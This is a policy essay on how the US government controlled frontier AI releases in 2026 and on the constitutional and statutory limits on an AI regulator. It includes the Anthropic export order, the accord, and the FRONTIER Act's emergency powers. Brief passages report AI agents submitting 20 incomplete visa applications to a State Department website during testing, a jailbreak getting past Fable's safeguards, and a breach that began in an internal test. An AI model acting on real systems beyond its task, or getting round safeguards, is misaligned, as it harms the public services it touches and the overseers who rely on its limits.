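The June order required a framework within 60 days, which might have set a standard. The administration reportedly completed it in early August and declined to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. But officials could have published who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can appeal, without revealing any test questions.

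The administration's next step was much gentler. On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term President Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary document in which the companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have their boards review the results. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the president called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

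On October 4, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its report is due after 120 days, around February 1, 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the report will cover civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation as well as the dangers of AI. Clayton said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). His task force is considering whether to make incident reports mandatory. He pointed to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

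The task force met the six companies on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to check against.

### What happens to a company that refuses?

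| Measure | Legal duty? | Stated penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Review under the June 2 order | No | None |
| Export license for Fable and Mythos | Yes, if the order was lawful | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Limit on GPT-5.6 | No | None made public |
| August framework | Officially voluntary | Text unpublished |
| Accord and December 31 deadline | No | None |

A signatory that has no auditor on January 1 will have broken a promise but no law. Officials could still send it an "is informed" letter of its own, cancel its federal contracts, or review its next model slowly. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, predicts that once the NSA sees models first, officials will be tempted to drag out the tests instead of openly forbidding a release.

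No frontier developer has openly refused, so nobody knows whether officials would do any of this. Leicht thinks the companies cooperate partly because they fear provoking something worse. Anthropic is a poor example of refusal, since it had let the government test Fable and denies that it ever declined to fix a problem. Other developers may find its case more worrying than if it had refused, because taking part in the voluntary process did not protect it.

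### Scope, means and purpose

The Fable order was too broad. Even by the government's account, the danger was that hostile intelligence services would use the models for hacking, yet the order also cut off British banks, Anthropic's own foreign engineers and, in practice, every American customer. Officials could argue that a ban on only a few countries would be easy to evade because a Chinese agent can pose as a Canadian, but the order had the same weakness, since the order itself still allowed Americans to use the models and the agent could pose as one. The limit on GPT-5.6 is harder to judge because the public doesn't know what the government's testers had found.

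Whether the means were excessive depends on how bad the jailbreak was. If officials believed that it unlocked all of the model's hacking abilities, they had good reason to want Fable offline while engineers examined it. That would justify a few days, but 19 days is much harder to justify, particularly because Anthropic had said on the first day that other public models could find the same flaws. By June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Commerce eventually settled for a better filter and a set of promises, which it could have asked for at the start, with a deadline and a written explanation.

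Suspicion about the order's purpose comes from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic had wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". It also looks suspicious that GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says had the same abilities, stayed on the market without restrictions.

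Some evidence also suggests the order was not a vendetta. Amazon made the complaint, the government had reportedly approved Fable three days earlier, and officials lifted the order once they had a fix. While the order was still in force, they also restricted OpenAI, which had no similar quarrel with the government.

Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that a government trying to punish Anthropic would issue this order, and a 20 percent chance that a government concerned only about security would. The order is then three times as likely if the motive was punishment. Someone who had put the chance that the government wanted to punish Anthropic at 25 percent should raise it to 50 percent, while someone who had put it at 2 percent should raise it only to about 6 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how two reasonable people can read the same letter and still disagree about the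 motive.

### The charge of de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together create a licensing regime, though none does so alone. The government sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. The think tank describes two hypothetical cases, in which a president secretly gives one party's national committee early access to the best models before an election, or delays a model to help a competitor in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

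The charge is mostly accurate for June and July. Commerce required a license for foreigners' access to Fable. OpenAI needed no license, but it waited for approval that the law did not require. The evidence that this became a lasting system is thinner, consisting of cases involving two companies' models within a month and an unpublished framework.

The administration's defenders can point to the danger. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and it had warned the public about this for months before the order. A government that heard such a warning, and then learned that somebody had got past the safeguards, could hardly do nothing. The Center for American Progress, otherwise a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents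 a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. The urgency of the threat is a good argument for letting the government act within hours, but it doesn't explain why the reasons had to stay secret or why the order covered the whole world.

The breach of Hugging Face in July showed a gap in this informal control. Officials had focused on who could use a model after its release, but the breach began in an internal test.

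### Why both sides claim the case

To critics of government power, the events of June 2026 look like proof that they were right. The president had promised not to license AI models, and ten days later his administration imposed a license requirement. Leicht describes a pattern in which officials overreach, retreat partway under criticism, and keep some of the power they took. The Fable order fits this pattern well, because Commerce withdrew it but kept Anthropic's promises about future models and the option of reimposing the controls. It is a small example of Higgs's ratchet, in a crisis that lasted less than three weeks. The accord fits less well, since it left the companies to police themselves when the public was calling for stricter rules. But Leicht had also warned in August about intelligence agencies gaining control of AI policy, and two months later the president put his intelligence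 chief in charge of it.

Supporters of legislation blame the lack of a suitable law. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off orders. Anthropic took the same position on the night it shut down Fable, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process. Leicht is in both camps. He expects control to keep tightening, so he wants Congress to pass something soon, before a disaster produces a rushed law that gives the executive even more power.

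Critics reasonably respond that Commerce was already stretching a 2018 statute, and that officials could stretch an AI licensing act in the same way. The older law would also remain available unless Congress ruled out its use, as Anthropic's draft bill tries to do. Supporters can reply that officials stretch old laws most when none of them fits the problem. The events of June don't show who is right, because nobody can know what Lutnick would have done with a proper statute.

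This one case is enough to show that the government may control model releases even if Congress refuses to require licenses, contrary to what some opponents of licensing assume. It also shows that a "voluntary" program can work much like a mandatory one when officials hold a separate power to punish. It doesn't show how often officials would abuse such a power, and it is weak evidence that abuse is permanent, since the order ended after 18 days amid objections from security experts and a member of Congress and a lawsuit by a customer. The public doesn't know which of these, if any, changed Lutnick's mind. If it was only the private bargain with Anthropic, a smaller company with less to offer might have waited much longer.

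## Legal limits on an AI regulator

The US Constitution would limit an AI regulator whatever its statute said, and Congress could add further limits in that statute. A legal limit protects a developer only if someone can enforce it in time. A judge might have struck down the June export order, but the Commerce Department withdrew it before any court ruled.

### Is a model a kind of speech?

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to ban speech before it is published, a ban lawyers call a prior restraint. If publishing a model counts as speech, requiring a license to release one could be unconstitutional. Developers who make this argument usually start with *Bernstein*, the case about encryption exports.

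In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. He sued, and a federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and offered no court review.

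*Bernstein* has little authority today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. The panel had also stressed that much software is not expressive.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies such precedents to AI and concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This conclusion relies on a distinction between source code, which people read, and object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. The paper says the Ninth Circuit denied that object code is speech, but the panel expressly left that question open, so the precedent is weaker than the paper suggests.

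Even if model weights are speech, a law requiring a license to release a model might survive as an "administrative prior restraint", a permit system with enough procedural protection. The Supreme Court described that protection in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short fixed period, a judge had to decide quickly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected. If a court treated a model as speech, an AI licensing law that met these conditions would be fairly safe, but one that let an official delay a decision for a year would not.

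Mark and Scher are much less confident about classifying AI research, which would make it a crime to publish some findings. They expect courts to presume that such a system is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper on how to halve the cost of training would rarely pose such a threat, because other people would still have to use it to build something dangerous. The government came close to meeting this standard in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

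Researchers can also keep secrets voluntarily, which raises no constitutional problem. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got their own measurement of graphite wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Mark and Scher both want the government to constrain dangerous AI. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher helped write MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban some research. Their view that licensing would survive in court suits their policy goals. Their warning about research bans is more persuasive because it counts against Scher's own treaty.

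A developer's lawyer could argue that model weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated computer programs as speech even though a machine has to run them. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, and publish them so that others can do the same. But the *Corley* court still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, the government must show an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A court that followed *Corley* could agree that weights are speech and still uphold a licensing requirement, provided it was narrow.

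Lawyers also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. Mark and Scher think it protects text that people use a model to create. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it protects AI output because users have a right to receive information as well as to speak. Peter Salib replied in 2024 that the output isn't protected speech at all, since neither the developer nor the model is saying anything through it. If Volokh and his colleagues are right, an order that shuts off a chat service also interferes with its users' rights.

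Training a model doesn't publish anything, so a rule against unlicensed training carries less First Amendment risk than a rule against publication. Opponents could still cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information are both speech. A judge might answer that a limit on computing operations applies equally to weather models and chatbots, regardless of what anyone wants to say.

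### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a San Francisco tenant who had refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. But it held that inspectors could get one without evidence that his apartment broke the housing code, as long as they met reasonable standards for inspecting the area, based on factors such as the age of its buildings. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court also required a warrant to inspect an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm that had turned away a workplace safety inspector. It said that a neutral plan for choosing which workplaces to visit could justify the warrant.

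The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts. The government had a substantial interest in stopping car theft and needed surprise inspections to do so, and the statute limited when and what officers could search. *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept this exception narrow. The city had required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply. The Court noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards.

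Congress could try to make frontier AI the fifth "closely regulated" industry, which could allow inspections without a warrant. The Court said in *Patel* that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, and a government lawyer would argue that a very large training run does. But AI has hardly any history of close regulation. Surprise inspections are also less important for hardware, because nobody can hide 32,000 chips overnight, though a developer could delete files.

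An inspector could probably get a warrant to enter Larkfield's data center and so wouldn't need the exception. The engineer's call would be good evidence, and even without it a judge could approve a plan to inspect every cluster above a certain size once a year. The warrant would help limit the government's power because it would have to describe what the inspector may search. If it named only the usage logs, the inspector could not also copy the weights. A licensed developer might have to accept regular inspections as a condition of its license, but Larkfield never applied for a license and has not agreed to inspections.

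Officials might prefer to get records from Larkfield's cloud provider. Under older cases, people have little constitutional protection for records they hand to a business, such as a bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for cellphone location records. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's records from his phone companies, and the Court held that they generally need a warrant because such records reveal so much about a person's life. A record that Larkfield rented 32,000 chips for 90 days reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life, so a subpoena would probably be enough, as long as the provider could contest it before complying. A log of every program that one researcher ran for a year would be closer to the records in *Carpenter*. The researcher's stored files and messages deserve even more protection.

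If chips reported directly to the government, officials would not need to ask anyone for the information. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recommends limiting such reports to a few facts, such as whether a run has passed a compute threshold or snapshots of the weights. Reporting that a run has passed the threshold reveals little, but the weights may be the most valuable property the company owns. It is also unclear whether the government could force a chipmaker to help. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple unlock a suspected terrorist's phone, but it paid someone else to break in before a court settled the question.

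A home is harder to search. Suppose better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model on eight chips in a garage. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly nine times what a typical American home uses. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that pointing a heat sensor at a house to find lamps for growing marijuana was a search requiring a warrant. An appeals court ruled in 2018 that a city utility's detailed smart-meter readings were also a search, but allowed them because the city collected the data to run its electric grid, not to prosecute anyone.

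*Camara* may leave a gap, because the Court approved warrants to inspect whole neighborhoods without evidence about any particular house. It did so partly because housing inspectors were looking for bad wiring, not evidence of crime. If unlicensed training carried a prison sentence, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, police would probably need specific evidence about a house to search it. The Fourth Amendment would thus make it difficult to carry out the large-scale home searches that Howard fears. It would do much less to stop a statute from requiring every new graphics card to report its owner's activity, because courts have decided very little about such requirements.

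### What an agency can do without Congress

An AI licensing agency would need a clear act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that an agency claiming power over a question of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted that power. Mark and Scher conclude that this "major questions doctrine" rules out basing an AI license on older, vaguer laws. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

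The same rule restrains a president who wants less regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some of these laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws this way. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits challenging it, so a doubtful federal claim may have influenced the change.

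National security weakens these limits. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export statute from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review. Officials can therefore act faster under export law than under almost any AI statute, and companies have fewer ways to sue them. Mark and Scher accept that existing emergency law may let a president restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. A president who wanted broader power over AI would therefore have a strong reason to declare an emergency.

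Ordinary rulemaking has the opposite problem of being too slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer the important ones and then issue a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. This often takes more than a year, and OpenAI's models went from High to Critical cyber capability in less time. Mark and Scher think this mismatch is a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment.

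The delay also protects people. During the comment period, a university can point out that a definition would accidentally cover its laboratory. An agency can skip the comment period if it has "good cause", but if it does so routinely, the public loses its best chance to narrow a rule before it takes effect.

Congress also has to say what a developer is entitled to. If a statute promises a license to anyone who passes listed tests, an official who refuses one must give reasons and a fair hearing. If the official may refuse for any reason, the applicant may have no legal right that due process protects. Mark and Scher consider due process a minor risk for licensing laws, but they advise legislators to define this entitlement and say when it begins.

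### Tiers and licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who starts training a model above 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents and publish information about the model before releasing it. Larger developers must also register, undergo yearly audits, and publish a safety framework. The strictest duties begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

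If Larkfield had no revenue, it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. The tiers protect small companies well, but they are based on the assumption that danger grows with a company's income. The emergency power does not depend on the tiers, so the Secretary of Commerce could stop Larkfield's run as soon as it began.

Each developer in the top tier would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the organization's assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The two are very hard to compare. A model that might cure a common cancer could be allowed a higher chance of causing a disaster than a model that writes advertisements.

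Licensed assessors let the government check a company without putting officials inside it, but both the developer and the government have power over them. The developer chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A government official, the Under Secretary, can revoke their licenses, and must do so if a model they verified turns out to be unsafe, unless they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. They face no such penalty for exaggerating a risk. This resembles the FDA's incentive to be too careful, and it could let an official who disliked a company pressure its assessor. The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on the assessors' independence from the industry, but not on their independence from the government.

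### What an emergency order would do

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model within hours and justify the decision afterward. If the developer contested the order, the process could run like this:

1. On day 0 the Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary finding of danger. The developer must first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time.
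2. By day 10 the developer asks for a hearing.
3. By day 40 the Secretary, who may appoint the hearing officer, decides whether the evidence supports the order.
4. By day 45 the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
5. By day 135 the final order lapses too, but the Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, as often as new findings allow.

Courts normally could not intervene until the regulator issued a final order. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was unlawful or arbitrary. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

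Anthropic's models were under the June export order for 18 days. An order of that length would fit easily within the provisional stage, so the Secretary could issue it, get what he wanted from the company and lift it without a judge examining his reasons. He would have to send Congress a copy within three days, but the duty to publish covers only final orders. A decision to rescind a provisional order would become public, but a provisional order that lapsed might not.

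The bill lets courts hear a claim that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. The wording doesn't clearly cover a company that objects only to a particular order because it thinks officials are punishing it for criticizing the president. A judge might hear that case anyway, since judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has closed the courts to constitutional claims, but the company couldn't count on it. Defying the order to force a test case would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day and, for a willful violation, ten years in prison.

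The definition of an emergency is also looser than the word "imminent" suggests. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a disaster that could be years away. A court might adopt a narrower meaning, but Congress could make that meaning explicit by requiring that the harm itself be imminent.

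The bill has one unusually strong limit. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue to stop anyone who tried. But the limit depends on the reason officials give. In his June letter, Lutnick relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. An official could give the same reason under the new law, avoid the words "catastrophic risk", and argue that the limit didn't apply. To close this gap, Congress would have to name the older powers that officials may no longer use against AI models, including export controls on access to them.

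### The revised version

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill would leave stricter state laws in force, and that its full text had not appeared by November 29. Until it does, the July text is the best detailed guide to how the emergency power would work.

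The change could have a large effect on overreach. The July text would stop states from requiring developers to get approval for training or release on grounds of catastrophic risk. Under the revised approach, a state license might count as a stricter law and remain in force. The bill's limits on emergency orders bind only federal officials, so a company could win against the Commerce Department and still need permission from California. Supporters can answer that a state might act when federal officials are too friendly with the industry. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are stricter, which will be hard when one law requires faster reports and another requires better audits.

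The bill has also lost one of its selling points, uniform national standards. A press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the other main sponsor, quotes Representative Scott Peters praising such standards as an alternative to a patchwork of fifty state standards. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach. These rules would address a real gap, but they would also add duties to a bill that its sponsors presented as narrow.

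### A judge before the order

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to go to court before it could halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the outline that Anthropic published in June would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their yearly AI research costs exceeded $1 billion. A start-up with no sales would therefore be covered if it spent enough on research, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave it in its lowest tier. Larkfield, whose run cost about $173 million, would not be covered by Anthropic's draft.

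A judge is a good check on the government's purpose because the government has to state its evidence before it acts, and the company can answer. In June, Anthropic said that eight other models could produce the same attack as Fable. In court, its lawyers could have asked why those models were still on sale. Anthropic would obviously benefit from a law that would have made the June order much harder to issue, but so would any other developer.

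Going to court takes time, though perhaps less than critics fear. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, when waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days and can be extended. A larger difficulty is that the government would have to show a near-term risk of disaster. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A judge who knows little about AI may well wait for better evidence, and the model's weights could be copied to other people's computers in the meantime.

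Other bills assign the risk of delay differently. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, which would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. This rule, which resembles the drug law of 1938, prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through or object to everything on the last day.

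Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown, Broadband Breakfast reports. Consulting them would take little time, but it is a weak check because they all work for the same president.

### What each safeguard can prevent

| Safeguard | Overreach it checks | Cost in speed | How it could fail |
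|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers by spending and revenue | Scope | None | A dangerous developer has little revenue |
| Licensed private assessors | Means | Months to write the rules and license them | Assessors please the company or the official |
| Court review after an order | All three | None at the start | The order ends before a judge can rule |
| Judge's approval first | All three, especially purpose | Hours to weeks | The judge waits too long or trusts secret evidence |
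| One exclusive emergency power | Means and purpose | None, unless the procedure is slow | Officials give a different reason |
| Deadline for a decision | Means | Up to 60 days before release | The agency objects to everything in time |
| Expiry dates | Scope and means | None until renewal | Renewal becomes routine |
| Public reports | Purpose | Very little | Officials redact the reasons |

Expiry dates can apply to an order or to the whole law. Final orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no expiry date for the act itself. If the act expired after five years, for example, supporters would have to win a vote to keep it, rather than critics having to win one to repeal it. This would directly counter Higgs's ratchet. The drawback is that an unrelated dispute in Congress could cause the law to lapse while it was still needed.

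Public reports work best when they contain the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary redact a published order to protect national security, provided he described what kind of material he had removed and why. Congress could receive the redacted material in a classified annex. Redaction is reasonable for details of a cyberattack, but the same paragraph may contain evidence of an improper purpose, and members of Congress who read it usually can't tell the public.

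### When officials invoke national security

The United States has already tried combining expiry dates, judges and reports to Congress to limit a surveillance power. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI ask a secret court for orders to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court let the government use it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, on the theory that the whole collection was relevant because some of it might be. Only the government's lawyers argued before the court. Congress renewed the power several times, although many members seem not to have known how the government was using it.

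The public learned of the program in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute had never authorized the program. Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later and let the underlying power lapse in 2020. The safeguards had failed for seven years, but they worked fairly well once people knew about the program. An AI regulator with classified tests and secret orders could also exceed its authority for years before the public found out, and a developer that depended on its goodwill might be reluctant to complain.

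In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the president could wiretap domestic groups without a warrant to protect national security. But it left open what he could do about foreign powers, and the government can bring China into almost any argument about frontier AI. Judges also tend to trust officials who say that explaining their actions would help an enemy. When Congress reformed the surveillance court in 2015, it created a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances who can argue against the government. An AI statute could provide such lawyers in developers' cases, so that someone outside the government would at least see the evidence and have a duty to question it.
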